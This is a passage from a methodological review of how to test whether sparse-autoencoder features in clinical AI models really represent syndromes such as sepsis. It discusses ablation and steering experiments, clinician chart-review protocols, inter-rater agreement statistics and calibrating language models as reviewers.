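| Layer 6, delta mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, delta mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, delta mode, scaled attenuation | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

In three of the four experiments, the INR features had 1.8 to 3.1 times the average random effect. None of the four results fell clearly outside the random range, and the researchers describe them as suggestive but not formally significant.

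The evidence is weaker than "three of four" suggests because that count includes an effect in the wrong direction. In the full-reconstruction experiment, suppressing the INR features strengthened the warfarin effect, though the team expected it to weaken. Only the two layer-9 experiments had an effect that was both larger than the random average and in the expected direction.

The −0.140 is also hard to interpret. If the effect before the intervention was close to 0.052, a change of −0.140 would reverse it, and warfarin would appear to lower INR. The attenuation formula may explain this, because it multiplies each feature by $1 - \alpha\sigma$. If $\alpha$ is 5, as the experiment's name suggests, the multiplier is negative for any feature with $\sigma$ above 0.2, which reverses the feature instead of weakening it.

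The experiments also had little chance of producing a clear positive result. Removing the warfarin effect completely would produce a change of about −0.052, but random features in the ordinary layer-9 experiment produced changes as large as −0.06. The test therefore doesn't show whether FlatASCEND uses its INR features. A sepsis test of the same size would probably be just as inconclusive unless the feature's effect were much larger.

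### Removing the highest-ranked features

Yeo and colleagues found a clearer effect by removing many features at once. Their selector ranks the features behind each patient's predicted risk of death. In 500 intensive-care episodes, they set the selected features to zero in ranked order and compared the result with removing them in random order, averaged over ten trials. The difference was largest at 26 features, where ranked removal moved the predicted probability by 17.0 percentage points and random removal moved it by 9.9. The two orders gave the same result at 64, when all the selected features had been removed. The pattern was similar in later patients from MIMIC-IV.

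This is good evidence that the ranking identifies influential features, although the team had trained the selector partly to find features whose removal changes the prediction. It is much weaker evidence about any single feature, because one labelled "acute kidney injury" could be among the 26 and contribute nothing. The measure also doesn't show whether the predicted risk rose or fell, so it can't establish that removing a danger sign lowered the predicted risk.

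The ablated predictions used the autoencoder's reconstruction, while the comparison prediction came from the original model, so both the 17.0 and the 9.9 include some reconstruction error. The gap between them is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone.

### Measuring unwanted effects

An intervention that weakens the intended concept can also damage everything else. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues developed a way to measure this. They studied three models of electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) using data from 3,036 people, about 30% of whom had abnormal recordings.

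For a concept such as abnormality, the team ranked the features by how closely their directions matched it. They then fixed a growing fraction $f$ of the top features at their average values in a target group, such as people with normal EEGs. Two simple classifiers, trained beforehand and then frozen, measured how well the target concept and a second, "off-target" concept could still be read. The selectivity score is the area between the two curves:

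$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{off-target}}(f) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\,df$$

To calculate excess selectivity, the team subtracts the score obtained by fixing features in random order. In a hypothetical example, if the average AUROC over the sweep is 0.60 for the target and 0.80 for the off-target concept, the area is 0.20. If random ordering gives 0.05, the excess selectivity is 0.15.

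Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues could remove information about either abnormality or age fairly selectively from the later layers of one model, SleepFM. In another model, REVE, abnormality was easy to read, but removing it damaged information about age to a similar degree. They call the worst cases "wrecking-ball" interventions because information about both concepts is lost together. Sex was only weakly readable in all three models, so there was little to remove.

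REVE clearly used information about abnormality, since it told normal from abnormal recordings with an AUROC of 0.944 after being fine-tuned for that task. Its low selectivity means only that the intervention couldn't isolate that information, not that the model didn't use it.

For sepsis, the off-target concepts should include age, sedation, and organ failure without infection. The EEG study used one off-target concept at a time, so an intervention that looked selective could still have damaged another concept. The tester should also record the health-record model's own forecasts. The frozen classifiers used by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues show which information an intervention removed from the activations, but the model's output might not depend on that information.

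### Steering towards a diagnosis assigned by experts

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* used diagnoses that trained coders had assigned to hospital notes, rather than automatic labelling. For each ICD-9 chapter, the researchers averaged the feature activations of notes inside the chapter, subtracted the average for notes outside it, and used the decoder to turn the difference into a direction. They added this direction at the last position before the model chose a chapter. They tried every layer and a range of strengths on half of the notes, then tested the best setting on the other half.

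In the four Qwen models that could do the task properly, the correct chapter's probability rose by 4.1 to 6.9 percentage points, from starting values between 37.6% and 58.1%. The gains in the Gemma models were at most 1.9 points. Negative strengths lowered the probability, as expected if the models use the direction.

Because the questions were multiple-choice, one control tested whether the chapter direction was simply pushing the model towards a letter such as "H", without involving any medical information. Qwen3-8B-Base provided evidence against this, since its chapter directions were almost perpendicular to the directions that produce the answer letters (a cosine of 0.003), and adding the letter directions didn't reproduce the effect.

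The team also steered three models as the models generated free-text diagnoses. Steering along the correct direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes. Random directions did worse, and directions for the wrong chapter did worst. The gain was significant by itself in two models.

Two details of the setup make the results harder to apply to syndromes. The notes included the discharge diagnosis, so a model could classify many patients without inferring anything from their symptoms. The mismatched chapter names and code ranges also appeared in the answer options, so it is unclear what a "correct" answer meant for some patients.

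Steering can also make a model respond to information that it normally ignores. Adding the correct direction to II-Medical-8B, the model that nearly always gave the same answer, raised the correct answer's probability from 0.062 to 0.135, while random directions added only 0.016. The later layers could evidently respond to the direction, but it was barely reflected in the model's usual answers. A tester therefore needs ablation results as well as steering results to claim that a model ordinarily uses a sepsis feature.

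### When the model relies on the wrong thing

A feature can pass all of these tests without representing the syndrome. Suppose a hospital's protocol calls for a lactate test whenever a doctor suspects sepsis, and a feature fires when a patient has had a culture and antibiotics. Zeroing the feature would lower the predicted chance of a lactate test, and raising it would increase that chance. The predicted chances of vasopressors and death might change in the same way, because patients with suspected sepsis are more likely to need vasopressors and to die. The model uses the feature, but the feature tracks the doctor's suspicion of sepsis rather than sepsis itself.

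Separating the decision to order a test from its result helps here too. FlatASCEND puts both in one token, but the tester can add up the predicted probabilities of all the lactate tokens to get the chance that someone orders a lactate test. The share of that total on the highest values is the predicted chance of a high result if the test is ordered. If raising the feature makes the test more likely but leaves that share unchanged, the feature probably tracks the hospital's routine.

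An intervention also can't show that the model has learned cause and effect in the body. *FlatASCEND* reports that vasopressor use was associated with higher mortality in the model's simulated histories, a difference of 0.069. The paper attributes this to confounding by indication, meaning that doctors give these drugs to patients who are already most likely to die. Raising a vasopressor feature might therefore increase the predicted risk of death. That result would correctly describe how the model makes its forecast, but it wouldn't justify withholding the drug.

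The same caution applies when the model correctly predicts the direction of a change. INR rises after warfarin in the training records, so a model can learn to predict the rise from the order of the tokens without representing vitamin K or the clotting factors through which the drug works.

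## Having clinicians review the match

The tests so far compare a feature with a rule applied to the record, and the record can be wrong or incomplete. A clinician who reads the full chart can often tell whether a patient had sepsis or only something that resembled it. In most published reviews, clinicians have answered an easier question than this, so a claim that "clinicians validated the features" can mean very different things.

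| Question | What the clinician sees | What a "yes" supports |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: is this a sensible name? | The name and the evidence behind it | The name makes medical sense |
| Fit: does the name describe these records? | The name and some records, but not whether the feature fired | The name predicts when the feature fires |
| Diagnosis: does this patient have the syndrome? | The patient's chart, but not the name or the activation | The feature fires in patients who have the syndrome |

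Reviewers can confirm a syndrome match only by answering the diagnosis question. A clinician would probably accept "sepsis" as a plausible name for FlatASCEND's white-cell and antibiotic feature (658), and the name might fit most of its strongest records too. But reviewers have to read the charts to find out how many of those patients were recovering from surgery and taking preventive antibiotics. Charts include much that the model's tokens leave out, such as doctors' notes, scans and the course of the illness. Reviewers also need charts from patients in whom the feature did not activate, to find out how many septic patients it misses.

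### High ratings and low agreement

Yeo and colleagues had four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rate the plausibility of 30 of the labels that a language model had written for the Temporal Island dictionary. They used a scale from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("accurate and clinically meaningful"). The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a 1.

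These are good scores, but the clinicians saw each label next to the evidence the language model had used to write it: the feature's three main variables, its association with death, and up to ten example patients. They could judge whether the label was a reasonable summary of that evidence, but not whether it would hold for other patients. The team also didn't include any deliberately wrong labels for comparison. If the raters would have given 3.9 to a label borrowed from another feature, an average of 4.2 would be very weak evidence that the labels fit their own features.

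The raters often disagreed about which labels were good. Cohen's kappa, weighted to give partial credit for close ratings, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of raters, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most ratings were 4 or 5, which makes a high kappa hard to achieve. Two ratings of the same label differed by only 0.77 points on average.

The low ratings are more useful than the averages. Six labels received a 2 from at least one clinician. A common reason was that the label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the feature's variables couldn't distinguish between types of shock. The same objection would often apply to the label "sepsis".

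The same clinicians also compared written explanations of the model's predictions for 50 patients. A language model wrote two explanations for each patient, one using five labelled features and the other using individual measurements chosen by Integrated Gradients, a standard method that scores how much each input value influenced the prediction. The clinicians judged which explanation better identified clinical concepts without knowing which method each one used. The majority preferred the labelled features for 39 patients and the individual measurements for 4. For deciding what to do next, they found the labelled features more useful for 23 patients and the individual measurements more useful for 9, with 18 ties.

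Agreement about individual patients was very low. Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, was 0.04 for clinical concepts, 0.18 for usefulness, and −0.06 for how faithfully each explanation conveyed its source analysis. Yeo and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in how readily the raters called a tie. They note that when two raters both stated a preference on clinical concepts, they agreed 68% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 64%, given how often each rater preferred the labelled features. The clinicians generally liked the format, but there is little sign that they agreed on which patients it worked better for.

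The researchers then tested how much of this preference came from the names. They removed the labels and descriptions, kept each feature's variables, weights and time windows, and had a language model judge the explanations. The features had led Integrated Gradients 33 to 15 on clinical concepts, but led only 24 to 23 without the labels. In another comparison, a language model grouped each patient's Integrated Gradients measurements into concepts of its own, and this version beat the labelled features 39 to 11. Clinicians might judge these versions differently, but the results suggest that a judge can prefer fluent clinical wording regardless of which method supplied the evidence.

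### Why plausible names come easily

A reviewer who sees a feature's proposed name first tends to look for evidence that supports it. If the name is "sepsis", a high white count looks like infection and low blood pressure looks like shock. The same two findings would seem equally natural if the name were "recovery from heart surgery".

Reviewers also usually see a feature's strongest examples, which its name fits best. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) measured this in *Explanations that Transfer*, using a system that retrieves medical passages. They gave a language model each feature's description and asked how likely the feature was to fire on a new passage. The model's average estimate was 0.45 when the feature was among the passage's five strongest and 0.21 when it ranked between 16th and 20th, although the feature was active in both cases.

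The third reason is that clinicians are good at connecting findings, since they do it every day. For example, Yeo and colleagues' feature for severe metabolic acidosis also includes a type of insulin. It isn't an obvious fit, but the researchers suggest that it may reflect diabetic patients in the data. They may well be right, but a clinician could explain many other variables in its place just as plausibly.

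An ordinary sparse autoencoder produced a more extreme example. Its ten most important features for one patient fired in every patient in the dataset. The language model named each feature from the patients who activated it most strongly, so the names of this patient's features included "stable vital signs", "tachycardia with hemodynamic instability" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors". Each name probably fit the patients it was based on, so a reviewer who checked one feature at a time against those patients could have approved every name.

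### The critique by Ghassemi and colleagues

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a broader version of this argument. Much of its case concerns heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. A heat map may show that a model used one region of a chest X-ray, but not what in that region influenced the prediction. Doctors have to infer that themselves, and they will tend to assume that the model relied on what a doctor would have seen there. The paper concludes that current explanation methods can't justify trust in a decision about an individual patient, and recommends thorough validation of the model's performance instead.

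Named features leave a reader less to guess than heat maps do, because a Temporal Island feature specifies which variables it combines and when it was active. This advantage doesn't extend to the feature's name, which someone adds afterwards. Names accounted for most of the features' advantage in the label-removal test.

Another reply is that validation alone may not reveal why a model works. A model that relies on antibiotic orders could pass validation at several hospitals with similar habits, and looking at its features might expose the problem. Ghassemi and colleagues largely accept this use, since they see a role for explanations in troubleshooting and auditing. But an explanation used this way only suggests what to test. An auditor who suspects that a "sepsis feature" tracks antibiotics still has to check using chart review and interventions.

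The critique therefore applies most strongly to displaying a plausible label beside one patient's risk score, and much less to a feature whose match with a syndrome has held up in a blinded comparison with patients' actual diagnoses.

### Reviews that a feature could fail

A more informative review gives clinicians a task with a right answer. An early example, *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), studied a language model that assigns ICD codes to hospital notes. The reviewers, a licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee, were both collaborators on the project. They saw five words in context, four that activated a feature most strongly and one chosen at random from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

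The reviewers succeeded for 49% of features from one type of sparse autoencoder and 56% from another. Both rates are more than twice the guessing rate and would have looked convincing on their own, but the reviewers also succeeded for 44% of features from a random encoder. With 100 samples per encoder, even the gap between 56% and 44% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

Bouchacourt and Brison tested fit more directly. Five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the company that ran the study, read a feature's description and a passage, then independently rated how likely the feature was to fire on that passage. Their averaged ratings were correct for 27 of 30 passages, with an AUROC of 0.92. In all three errors, the feature fired when the clinicians expected it not to.

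This is the best result in any of these reviews, but the sample was favorable because the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. Across a broader set of features, the language model that made the same kind of prediction had an average AUROC of 0.74. The feature was inactive in the negative passages, but the researchers didn't select them for similarity to the positive ones, so a description such as "kidney disease" could pass without anyone checking whether the feature also fires for bladder disease.

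Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues, in *CytoSAE* (2025), studied features from images of blood cells and ran two different kinds of review. In one, a specialist with about 15 years' experience looked at the images that most activated 50 features and noted whether each feature represented a meaningful concept. The paper reports that the features captured relevant aspects of cell shape, but not how many the specialist judged meaningful.

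For the other review, the team chose 100 features that differed most between two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, 50 for each subtype. Experts then had the harder task of judging whether each feature showed something a specialist would recognise as specific to its subtype. They accepted 32 of 50 for one subtype (CBFB::MYH11) and only 10 of 50 for the other (PML::RARA). The paper doesn't describe any blinding, so the experts may have known which subtype each feature was supposed to represent. Even so, they rejected 58 of the 100. All 100 features were associated with a subtype in the data, so the rejections show how often an associated feature isn't a recognisable sign of the disease.

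Direct inspection can also help when the usual sources for a label are missing. In *Glyph*, an image feature called I76 predicted later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. The radiology reports didn't consistently mention the pattern it detects, so a label based on them could easily miss it. Visual review of the scans showed severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Bowel obstruction can let bacteria escape from the gut, which is a plausible route to sepsis.

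The scans support naming I76 "distended bowel", a finding a radiologist can check. Someone who started from the associations might have called it a sepsis feature instead. Nearly half of *Glyph*'s high-risk image features had no consistent counterpart in the reports, so naming features from the reports alone would describe many of them poorly.

### A stronger protocol

None of these reviews asked clinicians to diagnose a syndrome from patients' charts. *Glyph* acknowledges that clinicians could correct its coded diagnoses and their timing, at the cost of extensive chart review. A review that tests a sepsis match would run as follows:

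1. Write down the criteria before anyone opens a chart. They should state what counts as infection, when organ failure has a better explanation, how to record an uncertain case, and what result would count against the match.
2. Select patients from every level of activation, including patients in whom the feature never fires. Add patients with the similar conditions named in the original protocol.
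3. Add patients selected by decoy features, such as the sedation feature and a random direction, and shuffle all the charts together.
4. Hide the feature's name, its activation, the model's prediction and the billing codes.
5. Have at least two clinicians from outside the project review each chart independently.
6. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything. A third clinician then decides the disputed cases.
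7. Reveal the activations and score the feature against the final diagnoses.

The decoys show how much of a result comes from selecting very ill patients. If reviewers find sepsis in 26% of the patients selected by the sepsis feature and 24% of those selected by the sedation feature, the match has failed.

Hiding the diagnosis completely is difficult, because an earlier doctor may have written "sepsis" in the notes. Removing every mention takes a lot of work and can leave a chart that makes little sense. A compromise is to require reviewers to list the evidence of infection and of each organ's failure, so that they can't just copy the earlier doctor's conclusion.

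The invented example below shows why all activation levels matter. The dataset has 10,000 patients, and the reviewers read 250 charts.

| Activation | Patients | Charts reviewed | Septic on review | Estimated septic patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 50 | 43 (86%) | 86 |
| Medium | 350 | 50 | 22 (44%) | 154 |
| Low | 900 | 50 | 6 (12%) | 108 |
| None | 8,650 | 100 | 1 (1%) | 87 |

A review of only the strongest examples would find sepsis in 86% of patients. Across all 1,350 patients in whom the feature fires, an estimated 348, or 26%, have sepsis. To get this estimate, the tester has to weight each row by its number of patients, because pooling the 150 reviewed charts with any activation would give 47%.

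The estimate for the silent group is the weakest. One case in 100 charts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or between 2 and 471 missed patients, so the feature's sensitivity could be anywhere from 42% to 99%. Reading more charts from silent patients who had cultures and antibiotics would narrow this range efficiently, since most of the missed cases should be among them. Those patients would need their own row in the table to keep the weights correct.

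### Testing the names separately

Chart review tests a match with one syndrome. To test whether the labelling method works across a dictionary, the tester can give clinicians five-way choices covering, say, 30 features. These would be like the choices Wesp and colleagues gave a language model, but with new patient records and wrong names taken from similar conditions.

A clinician who guessed would get 6 of the 30 right on average. Ruling out guessing at the usual 5% threshold takes 11 correct answers, since a guesser would get at least 11 right 2.6% of the time and at least 10 right 6.1% of the time. But a score of 11 is weak evidence that the names are right, because the clinician still chose a different name for 19 features. The report should therefore give the score, not only whether it beat chance, and list which wrong names the clinicians chose. If they keep choosing "organ failure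 without infection" for a feature labelled "sepsis", that feature needs a new name.

Adding clinicians makes the judgment of each feature more reliable but doesn't increase the number of features tested. If five clinicians review the same 30 features, their 150 answers are not 150 independent tests, because one misleading set of records can fool all five.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

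Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two clinicians review 100 charts, and each diagnoses sepsis in 30.

| | Clinician B: sepsis | Clinician B: no sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: sepsis | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Clinician A: no sepsis | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 charts. If they had made their diagnoses at random but at the same rates, both would have said yes in 9% of cases and no in 49%, for an expected agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this expected agreement $p_e$:

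$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.52$$

Researchers usually call this moderate agreement. Of the 40 patients whom at least one clinician considered septic, the two agreed on only half.

Kappa also depends on how often reviewers say yes. With the same 80% raw agreement, kappa would be 0.60 if each clinician diagnosed sepsis in half the charts, and −0.11 if each diagnosed it in a tenth. A report should include the full table as well as kappa, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a low value comes from poor agreement or from a sample with very few cases.

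### How far clinicians disagree about sepsis

Disagreement on real cases can be much worse. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (2016), Rhee, Kadri and colleagues sent physicians, most of them intensive-care specialists, five descriptions of cases with suspected or confirmed infection and organ dysfunction. Among the 94 who responded, Fleiss' kappa was 0.29 for choosing between five diagnostic categories and 0.18 for deciding whether the patient had any form of sepsis, although 83% of the physicians felt confident applying the definitions.

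The survey used the definitions that predate Sepsis-3, and all five cases were difficult. Agreement would be higher on an ordinary ward, where most patients clearly don't have sepsis. But a good review will include many difficult cases, because those are the ones that help tell a sepsis feature from a feature for organ failure.

Clinicians can also change their minds as results arrive. Klein Klouwenberg, Cremer and colleagues (2015), in *The likelihood of infection in patients with presumed sepsis at the time of intensive care unit admission*, reassessed 2,579 patients admitted with suspected sepsis. They found that 13% had no infection and another 30% had only a possible infection. The protocol should therefore specify whether reviewers judge the patient from what doctors knew at the time or from the complete chart. Reviewers can diagnose more accurately from the complete chart, but a feature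 computed from only the first few hours of data can't be expected to reflect culture results that arrived later.

This disagreement limits how well any feature can score. If a feature copied Clinician A exactly, its sensitivity against Clinician B's diagnoses would be 67%, its specificity 86% and its AUROC 0.76. A tester who used only Clinician B might call that a mediocre match, even though the feature did as well as another doctor.

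A feature can, however, agree with a clinician more often than two clinicians agree with each other. Suppose A and B make independent errors, equally often in septic and non-septic patients. If they agree on 80% of charts, each must be right about 89% of the time, so a feature that was always right would agree with either of them on about 89%. Agreement of 97% with one clinician would be suspicious, because the feature may have picked up that clinician's habits, or something in the record that both the feature and the clinician relied on.

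Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three clinicians would be right about 96% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous cases. The tester should therefore report the feature's score separately for charts on which the reviewers agreed and for those that needed a third opinion. A feature that fails mainly on disputed charts may still be a good match for a syndrome with unclear boundaries, but failures on undisputed charts are direct evidence against the match.

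### When a language model can stand in for a clinician

Having clinicians read hundreds of charts is expensive, and a language model can review far more. The model is well suited to screening feature names for fit, because its judgments can be checked against the feature's activations. It can also extend a chart review, but only after the tester has measured its errors against clinicians' diagnoses.

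In the Temporal Island study, the language model and the clinicians' majority both favored the labelled features on clinical concepts, but they rarely agreed on individual patients beyond chance (the average kappa between the model and each clinician was −0.03). The clinicians hardly agreed with one another either, so there was no shared standard for the model to match. The first step is therefore to refine the question until clinicians can answer it consistently.

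A model's probabilities may also need correction. Bouchacourt and Brison found that their language model gave 76% of its answers a probability of 0.1 or less, even though the test included up to three active and three inactive passages for each feature. The probabilities still ranked passages usefully, but a cut-off of 0.5 would have missed many active ones.

To calibrate a language model for chart review, the tester gives it the same charts and criteria as the clinicians and hides the same information from it. It should be a different model from the one that wrote the labels. The tester sets the model's threshold using some of the charts that have final diagnoses, then measures its sensitivity and specificity on the rest. The model can reasonably replace one reviewer if it agrees with the final diagnoses about as well as a single clinician who had no part in deciding them.

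The tester can then correct the model's counts for its known errors. If it diagnoses sepsis in a share $q$ of the patients in whom the feature fires, the estimated true share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If $q$ = 30% and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the estimate is 25%. If specificity is really 80% in these patients, because many have organ failure without infection, the estimate drops to 14%. The calibration charts must therefore come from the same kinds of patients as the charts the model will review alone, and the tester must repeat the calibration whenever the model or its instructions change.
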